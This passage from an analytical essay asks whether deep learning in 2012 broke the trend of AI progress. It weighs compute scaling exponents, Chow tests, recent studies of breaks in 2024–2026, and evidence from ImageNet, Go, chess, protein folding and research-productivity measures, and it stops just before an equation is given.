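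The same method works for the jump in 2012. The log error fell by 0.453 that year, 0.364 more than the earlier trend would have given. Dividing this excess by the exponent gives the extra compute, in log units, that would have produced it.

| Scaling exponent | Share of slope change explained by compute | Extra compute to explain the 2012 jump beyond the old trend | Extra compute to explain the whole fall in 2012 |
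|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 16% | 180× | 650× |
| 0.11 | 26% | 27× | 62× |
| 0.14 | 33% | 13× | 25× |
| 0.21 | 49% | 5.7× | 8.7× |
| 0.43 | 100% | 2.3× | 2.9× |

The last two columns have different baselines. The 62-fold figure compares AlexNet with the 2011 winner and assumes that only compute improved between the two. The 27-fold figure compares AlexNet with a system whose compute had grown at the usual rate since 2011, by a factor of about 1.5. Relative to the 2011 winner, the 27-fold figure becomes about 41-fold.

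An exponent of 0.43 is hard to believe. It is about three times the top of the confidence interval, and with compute growing by 0.6 doublings a year, compute alone would have cut the error by 0.18 a year before 2012. The actual fall was half that, so methods would have had to get worse every year. The largest exponent that avoids this is 0.21. At that value, compute explains all the progress from 2010 to 2011 but only half of the slope change.

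The calculation also makes the generous assumption that compute doubled twice a year. Between AlexNet and ResNet, the compute of a single leading ImageNet network doubled about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, an exponent of 0.11 explains only 16% of the slope change.

But the earlier slope comes from only two points, so a single entry can overturn the argument. Without NEC's entry in 2010, the log error would have fallen by 0.26 the next year instead of 0.09. The slope change would then be 0.24, and an exponent of 0.11 would explain 44% of it. An exponent of 0.25 would explain all of it without implying that methods got worse before 2012. AlexNet would have needed only 5.6 times the usual compute, instead of 27 times, to account for its jump beyond the old trend.

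The exponent is the other weak point. Thompson and colleagues got 0.11 when they measured the compute for one pass through a network, but closer to 0.07 when they used the hardware time spent on training. AlexNet provides a small check. Averaging five networks instead of using one took five times the compute and reduced the error from 18.2% to 16.4%, which implies an exponent of about 0.06. This estimate may be low, because averaging copies of a network is probably a less efficient use of compute than training a better one.

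More importantly, both figures describe deep networks, and the systems that won in 2010 and 2011 were not deep networks. If those systems gained less from compute, the slope change has an extra part:

raw slope change = change in other progress + β_old × (g₂ − g₁) + (β_new − β_old) × g₂

The middle term is the effect that faster compute growth would have had on the older methods. The last term is the extra benefit that deep networks got from the compute they received. Suppose, for illustration, that the older exponent was 0.05. Faster compute growth would then explain 12% of the slope change, the higher return on compute 20%, and other progress the remaining 68%. The 20% required both the new method and the compute, so we cannot assign it to either view by arithmetic.

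Inputs could more plausibly explain the 2012 jump than the later slope. Moving neural networks to GPUs had made them more than 35 times faster by 2012, which is within the range of 27 to 62. The 2011 winner's compute is unknown, but if AlexNet's compute advantage over it was about as large as the GPU speed-up, an exponent of 0.11 could account for most of the jump. However, the exponent comes from deep networks, so the calculation shows only that a deep network with a small fraction of AlexNet's compute might have matched the 2011 winner, not that the 2011 winner could have matched AlexNet with more compute.

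### How a smooth curve can look like a break

The standard test for a break, the Chow test, compares one straight line through the whole series with two separate lines, one on each side of a chosen date. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of points, the test statistic is

F = ((S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (S₂ ÷ (n − 4))

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the largest F is more likely to get a high value by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. The same caution applies to 2012, because people chose that year after seeing the record drop.

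A series also needs enough points on each side of the break, commonly at least three. With six ImageNet winners, that allows only one split, between 2012 and 2013, which would put AlexNet before the break.

A large F shows that one straight line is wrong, but not that anything happened on a particular date. Vera-Valdés proves that if a trend accelerates smoothly, the test will almost certainly reject the straight line once the series is long enough, and will also return a break date even though no break occurred. As data accumulate, the benefit of splitting the series disappears for a truly straight trend but persists for a curved one.

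Fitting two straight lines instead of one can greatly reduce the error even when a record has no break. If a record follows t² exactly, the total squared error around a fitted straight line grows with the fifth power of the length of the series. Splitting the series in half and fitting a line to each piece therefore leaves each with one thirty-second of the original error, so the two lines together remove fifteen sixteenths of it.

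An input-adjusted record can show this kind of curvature because the equation is wrong. The regression above assumes that each doubling of compute reduces the error by the same percentage. If some of the benchmark's test items are mislabelled, the error approaches a floor above zero, and each doubling reduces it by a smaller percentage. Thompson and colleagues also tried an equation in which compute rises exponentially with performance. It explained less of the variation on ImageNet, but they consider exponential forms plausible for the benchmarks they studied. Any curvature the chosen equation misses stays in the residuals, and the post-2012 terms can absorb it.

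One safeguard is to compare how well broken lines and smooth curves predict later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight candidate trends and four measures of AI capability that begin in 2022 or later. The candidates included a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several smooth curves, from a quadratic to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the early data, scored its predictions for the following months, then added a data point and repeated both steps.

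Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with a one-time jump and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. But for each measure alone, several smooth curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If a few years of frequent model releases are too little data to tell a break from a smooth curve, six yearly winners are certainly too little.

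### Breaks found since 2024

Recent studies have found breaks in April 2024, December 2025 and February 2026. They measured different things and adjusted for inputs in different ways, or not at all.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates its break to April 2024. The capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards. These rates are not adjusted for compute, and their ratio of 1.95 falls just short of the 2 that the paper had set as its threshold for an acceleration. In simulated series with no acceleration, the paper's method for detecting breaks raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the paper recommends it only as a prompt for further investigation.

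A rough adjustment divides the slope change of 0.337 by the paper's compute slope of 0.168, which gives 2.0 in natural logarithms. For training compute alone to explain the break, its yearly growth factor would have had to rise about sevenfold, for example from 4 to about 30. That seems far too much, which counts against a simple version of the input view. But the compute slope comes from ordinary language models of different sizes. Reasoning models also use compute for reinforcement learning and for working through each problem, and the return on that compute could be quite different.

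A record's trend can also change because a different developer takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 break was an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models then held the record for a while. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate that year, but it showed a similar speed-up, about twofold, in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, probably when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and the record combines two separate events. The 2012 record has the same weakness, since the drop came from one new entrant while the runner-up made no progress.

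The December 2025 break comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured the compute needed to reach a fixed score. *TasteVal* tested how well 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments. On each of eight tasks, the model proposed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, with a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. A model's compute multiplier is the compute that the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed.

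Jaffe and Sherburn ran a Chow test at every release date with at least three models on each side, and compared the largest F with the largest from each of 3,000 simulated series that had no break. The largest F was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The probability of a value that large without a break was below 0.1%. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The exact date is less certain than the existence of a break, since the break fell on the same day in only 48% of cases when they resampled the tasks and runs.

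TasteVal then scored the same runs by final result, ignoring how much compute each model had used. On that measure the break was not significant (p = 0.12), and a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months was adequate. So whether TasteVal shows a break depends on how the scoring accounts for compute.

The likely reason is that progress within a run flattens out. When a curve is nearly flat, a slightly better method reaches the same score much sooner, even though its final score is only a little higher. From OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.2, the final score roughly tripled and the compute multiplier rose fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 63% and the multiplier by a factor of eight. Both measures are correct, but the first compares final results and the second compares the compute needed to reach the same result. The same could happen with the 2012 record,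 where a given fall in error corresponds to very different amounts of compute depending on how flat the older method's curve was.

The compute in TasteVal is what the models' experiments used, not what was used to train the models, so the result is not adjusted for training inputs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the break against a single straight line. They report that the errors around that line were negative in the middle and positive at both ends, but a smooth acceleration would also produce that pattern.

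The February 2026 break is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, used figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under standard scaling laws, loss falls towards a floor and each doubling of compute reduces it by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the decline slow down. The break is therefore larger when measured against that prediction than it is in the raw data.

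The prediction assumes that compute grew steadily, which may be wrong. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, gw says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed in about March 2026, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and quickly used compute it already had. If so, g₁ in the equation above would be unusually low and g₂ unusually high, so much of the raw slope change would come from β × (g₂ − g₁). The accumulated research would add a level shift, which could easily look like a new slope in a fit to a few closely spaced models. gw treats this as the explanation that others have to improve on, but doesn't claim it is certain.

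Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. This makes it more useful than benchmark scores for separating causes. OpenAI's loss followed a single slow trend through 2024, while the benchmark record began rising faster in April of that year. This suggests that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from what developers did after pretraining. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 have no equivalent measure because their hand-designed stages involved no pretraining.

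## What do regressions on compute and data find?

No published study appears to have run the full test for a deep learning break, which would regress a benchmark record on time, compute, data and research effort, with a term for a change in 2012. Three studies of ImageNet have good figures for compute, but their data start with AlexNet, so they cannot compare deep learning with earlier methods. Two other studies cover decades on both sides of 2012, but they measure inputs more crudely and fit a single relationship to the whole period.

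The ImageNet studies estimate the scaling exponent needed to adjust for compute, and they measure how fast deep learning improved at fixed compute after it became the dominant approach. The studies covering longer periods show whether progress after 2012 was faster than growth in inputs would predict.

### Compute and a time trend on ImageNet

Thompson and colleagues got their exponent of 0.11 by regressing the logarithm of ImageNet error on the logarithm of compute per pass for 51 deep networks. Only 62 of the 166 ImageNet models they found in the literature were described in enough detail to work out the compute.

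Compute explained 43% of the variance in log error. Adding the year of publication raised this to 55% and left the exponent on compute at 0.11. At fixed compute, the error fell by about 9% a year. A tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by 22%, about as much as three years of progress at that rate. Thompson and colleagues therefore equate algorithmic progress with a doubling of compute every 11 months.

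These percentages of variance are not shares of progress. The 43% describes differences among all 51 networks, including small and large networks from the same year. A field could make all its progress through better algorithms and still have a high percentage if its larger networks beat its smaller ones.

In 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised the analysis with 80 networks and a better measure of compute, which counts every operation in training, including any earlier training on other data.

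| Version | Networks | Exponent, compute only | Variance explained | Exponent with time trend | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51 | 0.11 | 43% | 0.11 | 55% |
| 2022 | 80 | 0.082 | 71% | 0.065 | 82% |

In the revised version, three years of algorithmic progress still have the same effect as ten times the compute, because both estimated effects shrank in proportion. But the exponent on compute now drops by a fifth when the regression includes the year. Later networks used more compute and also had better algorithms, so a regression without the year attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute.

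A record series contains only the best systems, which might use compute better than the average network. Thompson and colleagues checked this by fitting a line to the most efficient tenth of networks instead of the average. The exponent was 0.084, almost the same as for all networks.

Experiments on a single design can give larger exponents. When researchers vary the size of NASNet, a network designed by a search program, the error falls with an exponent of about 0.19. Thompson and colleagues distrust such figures because a large exponent may only mean that the small versions perform poorly. If NASNet's trend held at larger sizes, a version with as much compute as one of the largest vision networks would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record at the time. Nobody had built such a network, so they doubt that the trend holds.

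All these exponents are for top-1 error, which is based only on a system's first guess, but the ImageNet competition scored top-5 error. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the 2015 winner, top-1 error fell from about 37% to 23% and top-5 error from 17% to 6.7%. The logarithm of top-5 error fell about twice as far, so its exponent should be roughly double, or 0.13 to 0.22 for the estimates in the table.

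This changes the ImageNet calculation, which applied an exponent of 0.11 to top-5 errors. With an exponent of 0.13 to 0.22, faster growth in compute explains 30 to 50% of the slope change instead of about a quarter. AlexNet would have needed 5 to 16 times the usual compute, instead of 27 times, for compute to explain its jump beyond the old trend. The conversion is rough and comes from a single pair of networks, but it makes the input view noticeably more plausible, especially for the jump.

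### The compute needed to match AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured compute-equivalent gains directly. They retrained AlexNet with standard code and used its top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, as the target. They then counted the operations that each of 15 later designs needed to reach it.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same seven years. Most of the reduction in compute came from faster learning, since EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 rounds of training instead of 90. Each round also took half as many operations.

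Hernandez and Brown credit several changes, including sparser connections, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) and residual connections (which let a signal skip layers). They did not test most of these separately, and they warn that savings from different changes may not simply multiply.

With a target this low, a better network can look worse than an earlier one. VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final error was much lower.

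The savings seem to have come fastest just after AlexNet, but most of the difference in pace would disappear if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 rounds, when it had already reached 78.8%. With all 90 rounds counted, GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, which is a halving every 11 months. From then until 2019 the requirement halved about every 17 months. With only 62 rounds counted, GoogLeNet's saving would be about threefold, a halving every 15 months, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the total saving would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

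The main limitation of the 44-fold figure as a test of the deep learning break is that it uses AlexNet as the baseline. It therefore excludes AlexNet's own advantage over the systems of 2011, which is the level shift in question. Hernandez and Brown believe that this advantage was significant, but they did not try to measure it. They argue more generally that the first system to reach a new level of performance may reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more, since scaling up its predecessors to that level could take an extremely large amount. If AlexNet's gain were that large, it would exceed the 44-fold gain of the next seven years. However, this is a conjecture, and their main example is a game-playing program.

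Hernandez and Brown also combined their estimate of algorithmic progress with OpenAI's figure for growth in the largest training runs. From 2012 to 2018, compute in those runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so what they call effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra hardware and running time account for 80% of that increase. This supports the input view for the years after the break, although they describe the calculation as speculative and think the 25-fold estimate is probably too low.

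### Dividing the credit between compute, data and algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 ImageNet models with estimates of their compute and training data. They took at most three models from each paper and left out later re-implementations, which can benefit from newer software. With their central estimates filled in, their equation for top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

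D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. For example, with AlexNet's data and 2012 methods, S(D) is 0.86, so no amount of compute could raise accuracy above 86%.

The year stands for algorithmic progress. One year adds 0.159 to C and doubling compute adds 0.107, so a year of better algorithms is worth about one and a half doublings of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data and found that algorithms doubled effective compute every 9 months on average, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms could therefore have multiplied effective compute by anything from 1.4 to 10 a year. The year's effect on D was too small to distinguish from zero,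 so algorithms mostly helped networks use compute better.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months partly because Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, whose accuracy is easy to reach. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy halves every 7.7 months, but the compute needed for 88%, which an older network might never reach, halves in less than a month.

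Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for an improvement among several factors. Because the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute a network already has, they changed one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averaged each factor's gain over all the orders.

AlexNet and the 2015 ResNet make a simple example, because they used the same data. ResNet used about 21 times as much compute and came three years later. The equation predicts these accuracies:

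| | AlexNet's compute | ResNet's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 60.7% | 68.1% |
| 2015 algorithms | 68.8% | 74.4% |

If the algorithms change first, they add 8.1 points and compute adds 5.7. If compute changes first, it adds 7.4 points and the algorithms add 6.3. Averaged over the two orders, algorithms add 7.2 points and compute adds 6.6, so algorithms account for 52% of the total gain.

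Erdil and Besiroglu report shares for 11 pairs of networks, including these four. ResNeXt-101 is a refinement of ResNet, and BiT-L and ViT-e are later Google networks trained on much larger private image collections.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
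| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Over the whole period from AlexNet to ViT-e, algorithms and compute contributed about equally. Algorithms had a larger share in the early years because the networks in those comparisons used only moderately more compute than AlexNet and no extra data. The equation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, so the larger early share is not evidence of a burst of new methods after 2012.

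The shares are also uncertain, because the single figures that Erdil and Besiroglu give depend on coefficients with wide intervals. Several quite different sets of coefficients fit the data about equally well, and without a statistical penalty on large values, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic results for data. Because the regression uses the year to represent algorithms, it counts anything else that improved over time as algorithmic progress, including the extra tuning that a growing number of researchers could do.

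### Why data that start at AlexNet cannot show a break

A break is a difference between two periods, and these studies observe only one. In a regression with a break in 2012, the term "post" equals 1 for every network from AlexNet onwards. If time counts from 2012, the equation with compute as the only input then reduces to

ln(error) = (a − s) − (b + d) × time − β × ln(compute) + noise

The data can show the yearly improvement after 2012, b + d, but not how much of it is the old rate b and how much is the slope change d. Similarly, they can show the starting level in 2012, a − s, but not the level shift s. A larger sample of deep networks would make the estimates of both combinations more precise but would not separate their parts.

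Such data could in principle show whether progress sped up or slowed after 2012, but Erdil and Besiroglu had few models from the early years. They assumed a constant rate of progress because separate estimates for each year would have been too noisy. They warn against concluding that the pace really was constant, since their data are "simply not sufficiently high quality" to show changes in it.

In the regressions by Thompson and colleagues, the log of top-1 error fell by 0.05 to 0.09 a year at fixed compute, which is about 0.10 to 0.18 for top-5 error. In the competition, the log of the winning error fell by 0.089 from all causes between 2010 and 2011. This rough comparison suggests that algorithmic progress alone was at least as fast after 2012 as all progress had been before, which favours the method view. But without NEC's 2010 entry, the earlier figure would be 0.26, and the comparison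 would favour the opposite conclusion.

### A model that covers five decades

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, reach much further back by using national statistics for the inputs. They treat AI research like an industry that combines equipment and labour:

output = A × compute^0.2 × labour^0.8

Compute is the total speed of the computers that American businesses own, estimated from yearly investment, hardware prices and depreciation. Labour is the number of Americans who work as computer scientists or systems analysts. Both measures are much broader than AI, but the constant A accounts for this as long as AI's share of each stays the same.

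They took the exponents from income shares instead of fitting them to AI progress. In the American scientific research and development industry, employees receive about 80% of the value added. Standard economic theory holds that in competitive markets each input's share of income equals its exponent, which gives 0.8 for labour and leaves 0.2 for compute. Only A has to come from the AI data, and it moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope.

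Douglas and Verstyuk fixed the exponents in advance, so they could not pick values to suit either view. But the 20% includes income from all equipment and buildings as well as computers, and they accept that it may be too high for compute alone.

If compute doubles every two years, compute^0.2 doubles every ten years. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years over the long run. Douglas and Verstyuk also compared the model with four measures of performance.

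| Measure | Observations | Variance explained | Data before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 22 | 79% | Decades |
| Language modelling (Penn Treebank) | 9 | 71% | None |
| ImageNet | 12 | 66% | 2010 and 2011 |
| Index of many benchmarks | 14 | 73% | A few years |

Researchers use Penn Treebank, a collection of text, to test how well a model predicts the next word. The index combines 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset. It rises when systems beat existing records, and it rises faster when the improvements are large, involve many of the recently active pairs, or occur on popular benchmarks. It therefore partly measures how busy the field is. Only 1,106 of the pairs have ten or more results.

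These fits are weak evidence about 2012, because any steadily rising curve explains much of the variance in another and only the chess series starts long before then. Another problem is that Douglas and Verstyuk measure ImageNet progress by the logarithm of accuracy, which has to flatten as accuracy nears 100%.

Performance on the machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, far faster than papers and patents. From 2012 on, however, patents grew about as fast as the benchmarks. This looks like a change in slope at the date expected for a deep learning break, although patents also reflect commercial interest.

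Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that compute for AI grew faster than compute in general. As evidence, they compare the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, with American investment in computer equipment. The ratio rose from 3% in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also cite Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of training compute, and say that the model would fit most of the measures better if AI's total compute had grown as fast as those estimates.

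These two pieces of evidence lead to very different answers. AI's share of all computing rose sixfold over 12 years while total computing doubled every two years, so AI's compute doubled about every 17 months. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute and constant labour, output would then double every seven years, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Training compute, however, doubled about every six months, and under the same assumptions output would double every 2.5 years. That matches the benchmarks, so no break remains after adjusting for inputs.

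The second calculation is the strongest support for the input view in any of these studies, but it probably overstates the growth in compute. The equation requires the compute of the whole field, and the calculation uses the training compute of single leading models. That can grow faster than the total if developers put more of their hardware into one model.

The chess results are also evidence against interpreting the gap as a break. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On this scale, the odds of beating a given opponent doubled about as fast as performance on the machine learning benchmarks, and the chess data begin long before deep learning. Performance can evidently outpace the model without a new method like deep learning. Part of the gap may come from the units, since doubling the odds in chess need not be as hard as doubling the number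 of papers.

### Chess, Go and protein folding

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the compute used by individual systems rather than by the whole economy. They regressed performance on the logarithm of compute for chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. Neural networks came into use in three of these fields during the period studied.

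| Field | Systems | Gain from ten times the compute | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

None of these regressions includes the date, so compute gets the credit for any other improvement that happened at the same time. The size of this error is easy to work out. If better algorithms add b points a year at fixed compute, then

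estimated coefficient = true coefficient + b × R² ÷ g

Here g is the yearly growth in the base-ten logarithm of compute, and R² is the share of the variation in that logarithm that the date predicts. For chess, g is 0.14 and R² is 0.88. If algorithms added 10 Elo points a year, the coefficient on compute would be 63 points too high.

Thompson, Ge and Manso repeated their regressions on first differences, the changes from one system to the next, which removes trends that compute and performance share. For chess, the estimated gain from ten times the compute fell from 242 points to 93 (standard error 55). Growth in compute added about 13 of the 37 points that chess programs gained each year if the lower estimate is right, and 34 if the higher one is.

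The true figure is probably in between, because first differences magnify errors in the compute estimates and so shrink the coefficient. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski, who compared chess engines at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware contributed about twice as much as software. That would be about 25 points a year. In Go, first differences lowered the gain only from 246 points to 209, so shared trends seem to matter less there.

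Thompson, Ge and Manso defend a causal reading on other grounds. Engineers in these fields run tests that give the same system more computing time, and the results improve. These tests show that compute helps, but not how much of a historical trend came from it.

Go is the best of these cases for seeing what happened when neural networks arrived. The paper does not report residuals (the gaps between actual ratings and the fitted line) by period, but its figures give some indication. The fitted line is

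Elo = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(billions of operations per second)

AlphaGo Zero, a neural-network program from 2017, had a rating of 5,135. The line predicts a rating of only about 3,290, even for a program running on the largest commercial supercomputer that Thompson, Ge and Manso mention. AlphaGo Zero played on far less hardware, so its rating was at least 1,800 points higher than its playing speed would predict.

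This residual is weaker evidence for the method view than its size suggests, because the compute figure leaves out training. Older Go programs did most of their computing during the game, so their speed in play was a fair measure of their input, but AlphaGo Zero did most of its computing in training. Its residual therefore combines the effect of a new method with that of a very large input that the regression does not count. Its rating is also hard to compare with older ones, which Thompson, Ge and Manso inferred from games against people, because no person was strong enough to test AlphaGo Zero.

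Chess has a similar problem because the measure of compute is the number of positions a program examines per second. AlphaZero, a neural-network program, examined fewer positions and spent more computation on each. Counting positions therefore understates its compute, which would create a positive residual even if the network were no more efficient.

Go programs had also improved considerably after an earlier change in method, the introduction in 2006 of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. In 2008 one such program, MoGo, was running on supercomputers. A test for a break when neural networks arrived would have to allow for this earlier change, or the trend before neural networks would combine progress from two different methods.

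The protein data are too sparse to show a break. Thompson, Ge and Manso reviewed about 200 papers from a regular competition in predicting the shapes of proteins and found usable compute figures for only five systems. Two of those were DeepMind's neural networks, AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, and the researchers had to guess AlphaFold 1's compute from a similar system. At the highest compute in the sample, the regression line predicts a score of about 89, and the best system scored 92. A line fitted to five points passes close to any extreme one, so this gap would be small whether the gain came from compute or from the method.

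A supplementary test on proteins is more useful because it holds the method fixed. The team behind Rosetta@home, an older system that generates many candidate structures for each protein, had measured how its results improved with more compute. The paper's text reports a gain of 3 to 8% from ten times the compute, but the accompanying table gives 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100.

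The discrepancy affects how to interpret the 6.7 points from the regression across all five systems. If the table is right, extra compute helped Rosetta only about a tenth as much as the regression suggests, and most of the 6.7 points also required better methods. If the text is right, compute alone could account for much of the gain. The table seems more likely to be correct, since its other entries are clearly on a scale from 0 to 1. The two gains are not strictly comparable, though, because Rosetta's extra compute went into making predictions, while the regression uses the hardware time behind each system.

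### What a direct test would need

The most important missing data are compute figures for the fifteen teams that entered the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011. These would extend the regression to an earlier period and allow a separate exponent for hand-designed systems.

Fifteen teams would still give an imprecise slope, because they cover only two competitions a year apart. A level shift would be easier to test. If the hand-designed systems that used the most compute had about the same errors as the rest, compute alone would be unlikely to explain AlexNet's jump. If their errors fell steeply with compute, that would be the first direct evidence for the input view from the years before the break.

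Go could provide a second test, mostly with existing data. Thompson, Ge and Manso have compute and ratings for 104 programs, mostly from before neural networks became dominant. An analyst would need to add training compute to playing speed, include the date, and allow for changes in 2006 and 2015. This would test a break three years later than the one on ImageNet, but the trend before the break would come from many programs over many years.

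## Does the number of researchers and submissions explain the gains?

A larger field can improve a record in two ways. More researchers have more ideas, which lead to better systems. They also make more attempts, and because a record is the best of all attempts, it tends to improve as the number of attempts grows, even if the average attempt gets no better.

Neither effect can explain AlexNet's win, since fewer teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2012 than in 2010. But effort grew quickly afterwards and may account for some of the later progress. The competition also shrank in 2011, so the trend before AlexNet may look slower than it was.

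### Progress per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates research productivity (the rate of progress divided by research effort) for computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy. For the economy, they measured effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

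Their best-known example is Moore's law. Chip density has grown by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall follows from defining research productivity as growth divided by research effort. Even if growth had stayed steady, the rise in effort would have reduced research productivity 23-fold. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

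Tamay Besiroglu applied the same idea to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis, measuring progress with 93 benchmarks and effort by the number of unique authors in each field. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports that effort in computer vision rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress. Language processing and machine learning on graphs showed the same pattern. Besiroglu estimated that productivity fell by 4% to 26%. This must be a yearly rate, because if effort rises tenfold and the rate of progress stays the same, productivity falls by 90% in total, or about 21% a year over a decade.

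If a tenfold increase in researchers did not visibly speed up progress, growth in effort is a poor explanation for the faster progress after 2012. The added effort may still have kept progress from slowing. If each improvement was harder to find than the last, the field needed more and more people to keep up the pace deep learning had set.

### Points, percentages and other goals

Critics say the Bloom measure sets too high a standard. An essay published by the OECD illustrates the dispute with crop yields. If a constant number of researchers adds the same number of bushels every year, the percentage growth rate falls. Bloom and colleagues would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, while others would conclude that the researchers are as productive as ever.

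What's New Under the Sun replies that standard growth models already allow for this. Researchers get better equipment and more knowledge to build on as the economy grows, so the models predict that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate, but the data contradict this.

For ImageNet, the choice of unit changes the result. Dividing each year's fall in the winning error by the number of teams gives:

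| Year | Fall in points per team | Fall in log error per team |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| 2012 | 1.57 | 0.076 |
| 2013 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| 2014 | 0.14 | 0.015 |

Productivity fell by almost 30% between 2013 and 2014 when measured in percentage points, but rose by about 10% when measured in log error. An analyst who used points would wrongly attribute the fall to a shortage of ideas rather than to the benchmark's ceiling.

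Both measures peak in 2012 at about three times the 2011 level, then fall below the 2011 level. On these figures, AlexNet's year was unusually productive, but the faster progress that followed took many more teams. However, the 2011 figure depends heavily on NEC's 2010 entry. Without that entry, it would be 0.066 in log error, and 2012 would hardly stand out.

Another objection is that researchers may be working on something the benchmark does not measure, such as speed or cost. What's New Under the Sun considers this for corn, where research effort rose 6- to 20-fold. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at higher yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95%, which seems too much. The equivalent fall for computer vision is 90%, which is easier to believe because Besiroglu's data include 56 measures of progress in that field alone, and a researcher who works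 on one need not improve the others. If the number of benchmarks grew as fast as the number of researchers, effort per benchmark would not have grown.

The magazine Asterisk reports a different kind of critique, based on work by Teresa Fort and colleagues. They found that the average American firm's patents per dollar of research spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The data vary too much to establish an increase, but they show no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues would predict. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, tripled per dollar. Asterisk concludes that firms still find ideas but have more trouble turning them into sales and growth. That trouble matters less for benchmarks, since a system can set a record without anyone buying it.

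### The Jones equation

Research productivity is a ratio, so it cannot separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of problems getting harder. An equation introduced by the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has a term for each:

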